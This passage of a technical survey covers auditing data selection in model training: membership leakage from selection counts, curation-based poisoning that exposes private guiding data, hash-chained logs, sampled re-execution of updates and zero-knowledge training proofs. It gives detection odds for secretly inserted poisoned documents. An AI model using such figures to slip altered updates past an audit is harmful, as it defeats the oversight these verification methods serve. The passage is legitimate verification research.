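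The nine methods tested select CIFAR-10 images once, before training, so the results are indirect evidence about online selection. When the methods kept 20% of the images, the count ranked a random training image above a random other image 84% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of four standard attacks. When they kept 60%, the count distinguished images in the candidate pool from outside images 97% of the time, compared with 52% to 54% for the standard attacks.

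The second result means that records can leak even if the model never trained on them. This matters when being in the candidate pool is itself sensitive, for example if the pool consists of patients who took an HIV test. But the score depends only on how often the rule picks a record, so a high score doesn't show whether the model memorized the record or how much the record influenced training.

The data that guide selection can leak too. In *Curation Leaks* (2026), an attacker adds altered records to a public pool, each designed to be selected only if a certain private record is in the guiding data. If the attacker then finds signs that the model was trained on an altered record, they can infer that the matching private record was in the guiding data. The reference data behind a learnability score might have the same weakness.

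An auditor needs details that could help an attacker if they became public. Li and colleagues warn that even publishing the selection method and the share of data kept can be unsafe. Giving the auditor the full log in confidence and publishing only totals for large groups would reduce the risk.

### Proof of training data

All the checks that use a selection log depend on the log being accurate. One protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would change every later code. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses this for a training ledger but notes that it doesn't prove the training happened as recorded. A developer could still have written a false entry originally.

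#### Repeating some of the training

A stronger check is to repeat parts of the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which the developer sends a complete record of the training run to a data centre that all parties trust. Staff there can rerun any part and check the data, the settings and the resulting model. This requires the developer to share nearly everything, and the results may not match exactly because of differences between chips.

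Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce the cost by checking a random sample of updates during training:

1. Before each update, the software records a code for the data batch and short fingerprints of the model's parameters and the optimizer's state.
2. After the update, it records new fingerprints and links the entry to the previous one.
3. For about 1% of updates, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.

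The developer can't know in advance which updates the software will check. If each check catches any false entry, the chance of detecting at least one of k false entries is

1 − 0.99^k.

The chance of detection is about 10% for 10 false entries and 92% for 250. An audit would therefore probably catch someone who secretly added 250 poisoned documents in different updates, but it would usually miss a single altered update.

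The method increased training time by at most 19% on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, in runs divided among several chips. It can confirm that a record was or wasn't in the training data, but confirming that it wasn't requires access to that data. The faster version relies on protected software and on the unproven assumption that the developer can't copy or alter it.

In selective training, a certificate's coverage depends on whether the certified update includes scoring and selection. If scoring happens before the update, the certificate covers the selected batch but not the rejected candidates or the reasons for rejecting them. If the update includes both steps, the certificate covers the whole decision, but finding a record in the certified data then shows only that it was a candidate, not that the model trained on it.

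#### Statistical tests and cryptographic proofs

Statistical tests require less computation. A language model temporarily fits the text it has just trained on especially well, so its losses at several checkpoints indicate roughly when it trained on each part of the data. Liu and Sharma point out that this can support a claim that the model trained on the declared data, but is unreliable for detecting undeclared additions.

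A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data or the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to the data and the trained model by publishing codes that would expose any later change. The developer then proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can later request proofs about other properties, which could in principle include a group's share of the selected examples.

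Loss-based selection makes such proofs harder. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes an option to draw batches from a shared random seed so that anyone can check which examples were chosen. This doesn't work when the choice depends on the current model's losses. The proof would also have to cover the scoring of every candidate. If the rule keeps a tenth of the candidates, that adds ten forward passes for each selected example. Proofs are already slow without this scoring. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and *OVIG* considers current systems too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.
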